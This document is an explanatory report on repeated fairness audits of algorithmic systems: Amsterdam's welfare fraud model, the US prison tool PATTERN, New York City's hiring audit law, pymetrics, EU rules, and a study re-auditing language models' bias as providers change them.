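Most of the detailed evidence comes from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Data protection law barred the city from handing over applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests for the city to run, and it returned totals for each group. The city could in theory have returned false numbers, but the ones it returned largely agreed with its internal reports. A bigger concern is that the city could not reproduce its split between training and test data. Its new figures for the corrected model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain.

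### The model and the city's measure

Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcode, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature so staff can see what raised a score. It flagged applicants who scored above 0.56.

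When the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether it deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in the Algorithm Register. Staff could also refer applicants whom the model had not flagged.

The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, which city employees had labelled as "investigation-worthy" or not. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7 percent of people.

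For its fairness measure, the city chose the false positive share:

false positive share = people wrongly flagged in a group / everyone in the group.

The false positive rate has the same numerator, but its denominator includes only blameless people. If p is the proportion of a group who deserve investigation, the false positive share equals (1 − p) × the false positive rate. The city chose the share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups.

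### The baseline and the correction

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors as a baseline for the process it wanted to replace. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged in each round.

| | Caseworkers | First model, stored applications | Reweighted model, stored applications | Reweighted model, live pilot |
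|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch or non-Dutch | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| Western or non-Western nationality | – | Non-Western, almost twice as likely | Almost equal | – |
| Men or women | Women | Men, by 14% | Not a target of the correction | Women, by 22% |

The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. Among investigation-worthy cases, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases it did the opposite. The example below uses invented numbers and a standard formula that produces this pattern:

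weight = cases expected if nationality and label were unrelated / actual cases.

| Past cases | Actual | Expected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 270 | 306 | 1.13 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 330 | 294 | 0.89 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 240 | 204 | 0.85 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 160 | 196 | 1.23 |

Of these 1,000 people, 510 are investigation-worthy, or 51 percent. If nationality made no difference, 51 percent of the 600 Western people would be too, which gives the expected 306. Before weighting, the proportions are 45 percent of Western and 60 percent of non-Western people. After weighting, both are 51 percent. The developer then retrains the model, multiplying the penalty for each mistake by that case's weight. A feature that predicted investigation-worthiness only because it was more common among non-Western people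 loses most of its influence. The finished model does not need an applicant's nationality as an input, because the weights are used only during training.

Whether reweighting makes the model more accurate depends on why the proportions differed. If investigators had been too quick to find fault with non-Western applicants, reweighting partly compensates for that bias. If the difference was real, reweighting discards some useful information. In either case, it doesn't correct labels that were wrong for other reasons.

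The correction achieved its aim on the stored applications, but it also appears to have shifted bias to full-time parents. Their false positive rate was already higher than that of other applicants, and the difference grew after reweighting. A city spokesperson later confirmed that the city's bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reducing bias against migrants overall would not guarantee fair treatment of subgroups such as migrant women.

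### Why the live pilot gave a different answer

In the pilot, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August 2023, while the Algorithm Register gives April to July. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were correct about as often as theirs. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women more often than men.

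Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low for live use, and the arithmetic supports this. A model trained on data in which half of the cases deserve investigation will overestimate the risk in a population where few do. If the proportion changes from p₁ in training to p₂ in use, and nothing else changes, then

true odds = odds implied by the score × [p₂/(1 − p₂)] / [p₁/(1 − p₁)].

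A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. If p₁ is 50 percent and p₂ is 7 percent, the true odds are about 0.096, a probability of 9 percent, and Smart Check would have flagged people whose applications were very probably fine. To flag only people with a true probability of at least 56 percent, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

A low threshold is a good explanation for the extra investigations but a weaker one for the reversal. If the city used the same threshold on the stored applications, something else must have changed between the two rounds.

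The applicants may have changed. The stored applications came from a period that included pandemic restrictions, and the pilot took place more than a year later. An auditor could test this explanation by running both versions of the model on the pilot applications. If the first model also wrongly flagged more Dutch people there, the reversal would be due more to the applicants than to reweighting. The city gave Lighthouse Reports group totals for both versions on all three datasets, so this comparison should be possible. The journalists' main comparison was between the first model on stored applications and the reweighted model in the pilot, so both the model and the applicants differed.

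The labels may also have differed between the stored applications and the pilot. Experts had reinvestigated the stored applications that the first model flagged, but the reweighted model would have flagged some different people. Unless the experts checked those people too, the city had to use the caseworkers' earlier judgements to decide which of the new flags were wrong. In the pilot, staff investigated flagged applicants as part of their normal work and may have applied a different standard.

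Chance is also a plausible explanation for the difference. Suppose the pilot included 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 11 percent of the women and 9 percent of the men. Women would then be 22 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the 95% interval would run from 9 percent less likely to 64 percent more likely. In a pilot of this size, a 22 percent difference would be statistically significant only if the model had wrongly flagged at least about a fifth of all applicants.

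The pilot had no comparison group, because Smart Check replaced the caseworkers' screening. Pulitzer Center reports that a person also reviewed each application, but a review done alongside the model is not a substitute for the old screening. The city could have created a comparison group by randomly assigning half of the applications to caseworkers and the other half to Smart Check.

Accounts of the pilot also conflict. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, describes a final evaluation in which Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. This is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse Reports' finding that the model flagged more people and was right equally often, which would mean it wrongly flagged more people. The evaluation was inconclusive on bias, which seems fair given that the pilot covered 1,600 applications and had no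 comparison group.

### Four verdicts on the first model

Lighthouse Reports published the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants as percentages. These percentages fit a sample of 876 Dutch and 345 non-Dutch people almost exactly, so the intervals in this table use those inferred sample sizes.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Gap (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% | 18.5 | 12.3 to 24.6 |
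| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% | 4.0 | −0.6 to 8.6 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of blameless people (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% | 18.0 | 8.9 to 27.2 |
| Blameless, out of flagged people (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% | −6.3 | −15.0 to 2.5 |

The model was clearly biased against non-Dutch applicants when judged by the false positive rate, but Dutch applicants seemed to be at a disadvantage when it was judged by the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch person was more often wrong. Non-Dutch people were about 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged on the city's own measure, the false positive share, but a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. The near doubling for non-Western nationalities is a stronger sign of a problem, although its precision is unknown without the group sizes.

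The percentages imply that about 47 percent of the Dutch applicants and 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants deserved investigation. Proportions this high suggest the sample came from past investigations, not ordinary applications.

They also show a weakness in the city's measure. Blameless people made up 53 percent of Dutch applicants in this sample but only 40 percent of non-Dutch ones. If the city had equalised the false positive share, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have been about 31 percent more likely to be flagged than a blameless Dutch one, because the same share of wrongful flags would have fallen on a proportionally smaller blameless group. The problem would nearly disappear among ordinary applicants, since over 90 percent of people in each group are probably blameless.

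### What the impossibility results prove

After reweighting, the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports goes further than the mathematics supports when it concludes that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another if the groups differ in how many people deserve investigation.

*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) cites the two best-known impossibility results. Alexandra Chouldechova's result applies to yes-or-no decisions and covers the conflict in the benefits example, where the false positive rates had to differ between groups because p did. The only exceptions are systems that make no false accusations or catch nobody.

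Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for risk scores. A score is calibrated if, in each group, 30 percent of the people who score 0.3 deserve investigation, and likewise for other scores. If a score is calibrated and p differs between the groups, the groups' average scores cannot match both among blameless people and among those who deserve investigation, unless the predictions are perfect.

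Although both results show that certain gaps cannot all be zero at once, neither rules out shrinking them all. If better information had halved the number of people Amsterdam's first model wrongly flagged in each group, without changing any other decision, every disparity in the table would have been smaller. The gap in false positive rates would have fallen from 18.0 points to 9.0, the gap in false positive share from 4.0 to 2.0, the gap in flag rates from 18.5 to 16.5, and the gap in false discovery rates from 6.3 to 4.7.

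Trade-offs are more likely when a correction only changes who gets flagged, without adding any information. An operator that reports a trade-off should therefore show that it looked for better data first. It should not cite the theorem as proof that a gap was unavoidable if more accurate records could have reduced it.

### Measures that converge while students lose out

McConvey and colleagues studied a setting where the operator can't improve the model. Colleges buy early warning systems that predict which students won't complete their programmes, and advisers contact the students the software flags. The vendor usually controls the model, so the college can adjust little except the predictions.

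The researchers had 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. They built a stand-in for the vendor's model, applied six corrections without changing the stand-in, and measured the results on 42,138 students. The table shows how two of the corrections affected women and men. One aimed to recognise successful women and successful men equally often. The other set separate thresholds so that the software would flag about half of each group.

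| | No correction | Equal recognition of successful students | Equal flag rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful women wrongly flagged | 3.4% | 0.2% | 40.7% |
| Successful men wrongly flagged | 6.9% | 0.5% | 36.5% |
| Struggling women missed | 56.1% | 83.7% | 12.1% |
| Struggling men missed | 40.6% | 73.4% | 11.8% |
| All women flagged | 12.2% | 3.7% | 50.9% |
| All men flagged | 23.0% | 8.6% | 52.4% |

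With equal recognition, the gap between successful women and men fell from 3.5 points to 0.3, and the gap between struggling women and men fell from 15.5 points to 10.3. But the software now missed most struggling students of both sexes because it flagged fewer people. A college that looked only at the gaps would have seen an improvement. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", in which the measures on a dashboard converge while the burden of errors persists or grows. The term does not imply an intent to deceive.

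Equal flag rates created the opposite problem. Advisers would have had to contact half of all students, far more than the 8 to 25 percent the researchers consider manageable. McConvey and colleagues describe this as equalising harm. That seems too harsh, because the software also missed far fewer struggling students. A college with enough advisers might reasonably prefer equal flag rates.

Two other corrections favoured the wrong group because they were designed on the assumption that the smaller group was disadvantaged. That group was international students, whom the model already predicted to succeed more often than domestic students. One of the corrections changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and widened the gap in predicted success from 16 to 20 percentage points. It also raised the proportion of struggling international students whom the software missed from 56 to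 77 percent. When the researchers set this correction to favour the group with the lower predicted success rate instead, it changed nothing.

The researchers could not check how closely their model resembled a real vendor's system, so the exact percentages would probably differ for one. But any college that judged a correction by the gap alone could make the same mistake.

### The decision to stop

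In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted to test it for about another 12 months.

The city went back to its caseworkers, who by its own measurements were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that the city was also choosing a biased process. His objection is a good one, because the city made no comparable correction for the caseworkers' bias. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

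In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, urged the city to abandon the project. It argued that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. An audit of disparities could not settle that objection, because a model with no disparities between groups would still have screened every applicant.

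Even so, there is a strong case for counting the decision to stop as a success of the audit. The reversal in bias may have been partly chance, but Smart Check had also failed at its main purposes, which were to reduce investigations and to find errors more reliably than caseworkers did. The city learned this after about 1,600 applications. By contrast, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the national government used an algorithm to create risk profiles, lasted six years and led to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Amsterdam's model had passed its bias test on stored applications, so without the live test the city would probably have put it into full use.

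## Laws that require audits to be repeated, 2018 to 2026

Amsterdam tested its corrected model on live cases to find out whether the correction had worked, though no law required the test. Legislators have tried to make repeated audits compulsory, which means deciding in advance who carries out the next audit, when, and what should follow a bad result. The US Congress required repeated audits of a prison risk tool in the First Step Act of 2018. New York City requires a yearly audit of hiring software, and the European Union has passed monitoring duties that do not yet apply.

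### A prison risk tool under yearly review

The Federal Bureau of Prisons uses PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) to predict whether police will rearrest a prisoner within three years of release. Staff add up points for age, criminal record, conduct in prison and courses completed. Men and women each have their own two scales, one for any rearrest and one for rearrest for a violent crime. The total places a prisoner at minimum, low, medium or high risk.

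The risk level affects how long people stay in prison. Prisoners with eligible offences earn 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days of approved courses and activities. Those who remain at minimum or low risk earn 15 days, or about 60 more days of credit per year of participation.

The statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 3631*, requires the Attorney General to compare reoffending among similarly classified prisoners from different demographic groups. Updates must reduce any disparities "to the greatest extent possible", although the Attorney General decides which updates are appropriate. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, hired outside academics Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque to do the yearly reviews.

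Their main test compares prisoners who have the same score but belong to different groups. It fits the equation

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × score + c × group,

where p is the chance of rearrest. If c is negative for Black men, police rearrest them less often than white men with the same score, so PATTERN overpredicts their risk. The reviewers convert c into an average difference in percentage points. In the table, a positive number means that the tool overpredicts a group's risk relative to white prisoners of the same sex, and a negative number means that it underpredicts it. All rows except the last concern rearrest in general.

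| Year of release (fiscal) | 2014–15 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| Hispanic men | 2.1 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Asian men | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 5.0 | 9.3 |
| Native American men | −13.7 | −15.3 | −14.1 | −11.4 | −12.5 |
| Black women | 5.8 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| Hispanic women | 5.8 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Black men, violent rearrest | −5.0 | −4.3 | −4.7 | −3.7 | −4.9 |

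The figures up to 2017 come from the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). Those for 2018 come from its *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023), and those for 2019 from its *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024).

For Black men, the error on the general scale grew in every round, from a difference that was not statistically significant to 6.6 points. The total rise of about 6 points has a standard error of roughly 0.8, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The last increase, from 5.0 to 6.6, has a standard error of about 0.9 and could be partly due to chance. The 2019 results imply that police rearrested Black men about as often as white men who scored some 6 points lower. This matters to anyone scoring near 40 points, the boundary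 between low and medium risk on the men's general scale.

The reviewers applied the same version of the scoring formula to every group of releases, so a change of method cannot explain the trend. They calculated the scores from old records, and everyone in the table left prison before staff began using PATTERN in January 2020. The series therefore shows how the formula's errors changed across newer groups of prisoners, but it cannot show how using the tool affected them. The National Institute of Justice suggests that arrest rates may have changed differently for different groups, but adds that this can't fully explain the results for Black women, whose risk the tool already overpredicted in the data used to build it.

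Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of reoffending. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the true overprediction on the general scale is probably larger than the table shows. The prison bureau has been working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure based on reconviction, but there is no completion date.

### What the Justice Department changed

The first review, published in January 2021, found errors in the data and code behind the tool. According to the National Institute of Justice, correcting them changed 37 of the 60 possible item weights. In a trial on the prison population of November 2020, about 11 percent of men and 10 percent of women moved to a different risk level. The department rebuilt the tool as version 1.3 and adopted it in April 2022.

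The same investigation found a bigger problem in everyday use. For more than 20 percent of prisoners, the risk level staff had recorded differed from the one the bureau's own computer program produced. Comparing scores by race would not have revealed this, because the reviewers calculate their scores by computer.

Version 1.3 corrected the coding but left the racial disparities about the same. The reviewers got similar results when they ran their test on the previous version. In April 2022 the Attorney General tried a different correction, raising the boundary between low and medium risk on the general scales so that more prisoners would qualify for the extra credits. This changed who was placed in the medium and high levels, as the next table shows for men on the general scale. It could not affect the figures in the table above, which depend on the scores and not on the levels.

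| | 2017 releases, old boundary | 2018 releases, new boundary | 2019 releases, new boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men not rearrested but rated medium or high | 50% | 39% | 41% |
| White men not rearrested but rated medium or high | 24% | 19% | 19% |
| Gap (points) | 26 | 20 | 22 |
| Ratio | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Black men rearrested but rated minimum or low | 14% | 22% | 23% |
| White men rearrested but rated minimum or low | 28% | 38% | 37% |

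Fewer men of either race now miss out on credits because of a wrong prediction, and the benefit is larger in absolute terms for Black men. But a Black man who is not rearrested is still about twice as likely to get a medium or high rating as a white man who is not rearrested. More of the men who are later rearrested also now qualify for earlier release. The department could use the same reviews to report an improvement in the gap, no change in the ratio and a deterioration in the error at equal scores.

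Reviews of PATTERN have fallen behind their yearly schedule. They appeared in January 2021, December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024, so the interval grew from 11 months to 17. In January 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* still listed no later review. The next review was due to cover people released between October 2019 and September 2020, including the first to receive a PATTERN score before leaving prison. Its results would still be hard to interpret, because the pandemic changed both releases and policing.

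Another weakness is that a statutory deadline has little effect if nobody outside the department demands the report. *Federal Prisons*, by Congress's audit office (GAO), recommends that Congress consider extending the department's separate duty to report on the Act each year.

### New York City's yearly bias audit

Local Law 144 took effect on 5 July 2023. Employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results and notify candidates, or face civil penalties (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

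The auditor calculates the impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. For software that gives scores instead of a yes or no, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of everyone in the sample. This can hide a larger disparity among the top scorers. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. About 54 percent of one group and 46 percent of the other score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only about the top 5 percent, it selects 6.1 percent of the first group and 4.0 percent of the second, and the ratio is 0.66.

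The public summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, and each group's rate and impact ratio. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the employer to do anything about a low one, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies as long as it posts the figure. The posted figure might still help a rejected candidate who sues under ordinary discrimination law, which gives employers a reason not to post it.

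Employers can fairly easily avoid the audit requirement, because New York City's audit law applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and each employer judges whether its own software does. About ten weeks after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black could cite published results from only five companies in *NYC AI Audit Law*. In a larger search reported in *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them and notices to candidates from 13. The remaining employers may have been breaking the law, may not have used such software, or may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. The study calls this condition "null compliance", because nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is true.

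In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches that the department had missed, while the department had found one. The 17 breaches are unproven, but a compliance rate that depends so heavily on who checks is a poor baseline for judging whether enforcement improves.

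### Can anyone compare an employer's successive audits?

An employer that has complied since July 2023 should have had at least four audits by now, more than most systems ever get. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of an employer's successive audits. Both searches for posted audits date from the law's first year, when there was little to compare.

Several features of the law make it hard to compare audits from different years. An employer has to post only its most recent summary, so an outsider needs saved copies of the earlier ones. One year's audit may use the employer's own records, and the next may use data that the vendor pooled from several employers or, where records are lacking, invented test cases. An auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, so a group with a poor ratio one year can be missing from the next summary.

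Small employers may also have too few applicants to tell whether a disparity has changed from one year to the next. Suppose the software selects 60 of 200 white applicants and 15 of 60 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.83, but its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.51 to 1.36. If next year's ratio is 0.75 or 0.95, the employer will have learned almost nothing about whether the disparity changed. The city could make the yearly audits far more useful by requiring employers to keep every summary online, with each group's counts and the version of the software, and to repeat one calculation unchanged each year.

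### Two audits of pymetrics

An audit can follow the rules and still miss the disparity that applicants experience. One example is the hiring software company pymetrics, which researchers audited twice in very different ways.

Applicants assessed by pymetrics play online games intended to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, the company trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation.

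In 2020, researchers at Northeastern University, with funding from pymetrics, checked whether the company's code enforced the four-fifths rule. Under this US guideline, an impact ratio below 0.8 may prompt an investigation. The seven models they inspected were constrained in training to avoid such a ratio. Researchers at pymetrics later examined selection rates across all applications and also found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

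In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied the models in use, using records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Across all positions combined, they agreed with the company's researchers that no racial group's ratio fell below 0.8. They then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

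| | Recommended overall | Ratio to white rate | Positions with enough data | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) |

The correction limits the expected share of false alarms to 5 percent, or about four of the 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. Those positions received about 40,000 applications from Black applicants, 26 percent of that group's total. If the models had recommended these applications at the same rate as those from the most successful group, another 11,513 would have received a recommendation. That implies an average gap in recommendation rates of about 29 percentage points within these positions, although the overall gap was under 6.

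An invented example with two positions shows how a total can hide this.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Position 2 | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Both | 1,100 of 2,000 (55%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 0.98 |

Most of the Black applicants in the example applied for the position with the higher recommendation rate, which offsets their poor treatment in the other position. Bommasani and colleagues argue that US guidelines already call for a separate test of each job. New York's official guidance includes a worked example in which a vendor combines data from several employers, but it does not address how this differs from testing each position separately. Under Local Law 144, an employer could therefore post a reassuring ratio from its vendor's pooled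 data even if its own position showed adverse impact.

Both audits could be right about what they measured. The Northeastern team checked a safeguard that operates during training, on the data pymetrics had at that point. Real applicants for a particular job may play the games differently from the people in the database, in which case the safeguard no longer guarantees the ratio. The small number of models could also explain the different results. If 10.6 percent of all models had adverse impact against Black applicants, a random sample of seven would include none of those models 46 percent of the time.

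In the later study, only 40 percent of applicants stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their totals too low, because they had to leave out positions with fewer than 30 such applicants. People who state their race may also differ from those who don't. Adverse impact can be lawful if the employer shows that the test predicts job performance, and the study did not examine whether the games do. The study period overlaps the 2020 audit, so the study is a second assessment of the same system and can't show whether the disparity rose or fell.

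A proper re-audit of pymetrics' models would be unusually easy, because the models give the same answer every time for the same gameplay and the company stores the results of the games. The researchers had the company run 939 past applicants through 495 models, including hundreds for jobs they had never applied for. An auditor could run past applicants through the old and new versions of a corrected model and see exactly whose recommendation changed.

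### Federal policy, Colorado and the EU

The four-fifths rule supports a legal theory called disparate impact, under which an employer may be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a group, even if nobody intended it. Bommasani and colleagues note that Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in 2025, puts that theory in doubt. Under the order, federal agencies must give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The order can't repeal Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, so rejected applicants may still sue. But most of them will never see the selection rates they would need, because federal law requires no scheduled audit that would reveal them, and federal agencies are now less likely to investigate.

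As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI law required companies using high-risk software to assess it at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. They also had to tell the state attorney general within 90 days of discovering that the software had discriminated. The legislature postponed the law in August 2025, before these duties took effect.

The EU's AI Act imposes the broadest duties. It classes software for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, among other uses, as high-risk. Suppliers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on their performance for as long as the systems are in use. A supplier that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately fix, disable, withdraw or recall it. Organisations that use the system must monitor it and report risks to the supplier. If the system is substantially modified, it must be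 assessed again for compliance with the Act.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products. Until those dates, the Act's high-risk rules do not require anyone to repeat a fairness measurement.

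The amendment may help the audits that eventually take place. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. An operator that is not allowed to record ethnicity cannot calculate a gap by ethnicity, so the wider legal basis could matter more to a future baseline than the delay does.

The Act doesn't define a fairness measure or a tolerable disparity, and this is its weak point. A supplier that finds an impact ratio of 0.7 must decide whether that breaches the Act. The duty to correct is stronger than any requirement in New York, but it begins only after somebody decides that there is a breach.

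### Who audits, and what follows

| | First Step Act | Local Law 144 | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | US federal employment law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The Justice Department | The employer, or its vendor | The supplier usually assesses itself | No regular auditor |
| What triggers a new round? | One year passes | One year passes, if the employer still uses the software | Monitoring is continuous; a substantial modification requires a new assessment | A complaint or an investigation |
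| Does the method stay fixed? | Mostly, by the reviewers' choice | The formula does; the data source may change | No set fairness measure | The guideline does; each case differs |
| What is public? | Full results by race and sex | A summary of the latest audit | A register entry, but not routine monitoring results | Nothing routine |
| What does a bad result require? | Updates that the Attorney General considers appropriate | Nothing | Immediate correction if the system breaches the Act | The employer must justify the practice if challenged |

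PATTERN's reviewers are formally the least independent, because the department that hires them also runs the prisons. Yet in successive reviews they reported a growing error for Black men. Congress had told them what to examine and required the department to publish the results, so neither could quietly drop the question. New York bars auditors who helped develop or use the software, or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The audit fee doesn't count as a financial interest, and an employer that dislikes one auditor's approach can hire another the next year.

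The terms of an audit contract may matter more than who pays for the audit. In the later pymetrics study, the company supplied the data but could not edit, restrict or veto the research. In the Meta settlement, Meta paid the reviewer, but the Justice Department had to consent to the choice. New York could draw on both examples by assigning auditors from an approved list, collecting employers' fees in a common fund, and having auditors send their results directly to the city. Employers could then still declare their software out of scope, but not after seeing a bad result.

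None of these laws clearly requires a re-audit after a correction. PATTERN is re-audited after a correction only because its reviews are scheduled at regular intervals. A New York employer that rewrites its software after a bad audit can wait until the next annual audit is due, just as it could if it had changed nothing.

### Fixed or flexible intervals?

PATTERN is the best argument for a fixed audit schedule, because its error for Black men grew from almost nothing to 6.6 points while its formula stayed the same. A rule that required a new audit only when the operator modified the system would have required none. Fixed dates also stop operators from choosing to measure at a time when the results will look good, and they avoid disputes over whether a modification was substantial. They produce a regular series of results, in which a steady trend is visible even when no single change between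 audits is conclusive.

However, a fixed audit schedule does not adjust for how quickly evidence accumulates. An employer whose software judges 300 people from each of two groups a year would need about five years of data to detect a 5-point gap reliably. Annual audits of that employer will mostly report random variation, and a run of inconclusive results may be mistaken for evidence of fairness. A large platform collects as much data in an hour, so waiting a year to check a correction exposes many people to a fault that the operator could have found by the next day. The vendor may also replace the model soon after an audit, so some auditors treat an audit as expired once the model changes.

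The two approaches work better together, as Colorado's legislators evidently thought. A law could set a maximum interval between audits that nobody can extend, and require an earlier audit after a correction, a major change or a set number of decisions. The regulator should also be able to order an audit, because an operator that judges its own changes will be tempted to call them minor. Small employers could combine several years of data or join a pooled audit, as long as the auditor also reports results for each type of job separately.

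The main delay in reviewing PATTERN comes from the three-year wait to see who is rearrested, not from the review schedule. The August 2024 review therefore describes people who left prison by September 2019. The reviewers could publish an early result using rearrests within one year, which would show a disparity two years before the main result. The National Institute of Justice had already calculated the overprediction of Black men's risk this way for men released in 2018, and found 6.9 points after one year, 6.1 after two and 5.0 after three.

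## Systems that change between rounds, 2025 and 2026

PATTERN's scoring formula stayed the same between reviews, so a software change could not explain its growing error. A company that rents a language model cannot rule out such a change, because it requests the model by name from a provider such as OpenAI or Google, and the provider can alter or retire the model behind that name. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated one fairness audit over 13 months to find out how long its results stayed true.

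### One audit on three dates

Facchini asked language models to act as a venture capitalist, read a start-up's pitch, and decide whether to invest and how much. The pitch, for a language-learning tool, stayed the same, while the founder's name and university varied. The name signalled gender and one of six origins. The university was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). This gave 216 combinations, and each model judged every combination 25 times.

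The first round, on 14 September 2025, covered four models. The second, exactly a year later, covered six. The third, in October 2026, covered six models and used six pitches, including the original one. The three rounds used 248,400 requests in total. The stored prompts from the first two rounds are identical character for character, so a change in wording cannot explain any difference between those rounds' results.

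By the second round, Facchini could test only one of the four original models again.

| Model audited in September 2025 | What happened within a year |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The host, Together AI, withdrew it in May 2026 from the service Facchini had used |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI still offered it under the same name, but its pattern of bias had changed |

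Every model gave founders from elite universities more money on average in all 16 runs with the original pitch. Facchini measures this premium with Cohen's d, the gap between the two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. The next table gives some of the results for GPT-4.1.

| Effect on the amount (Cohen's d) | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
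| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
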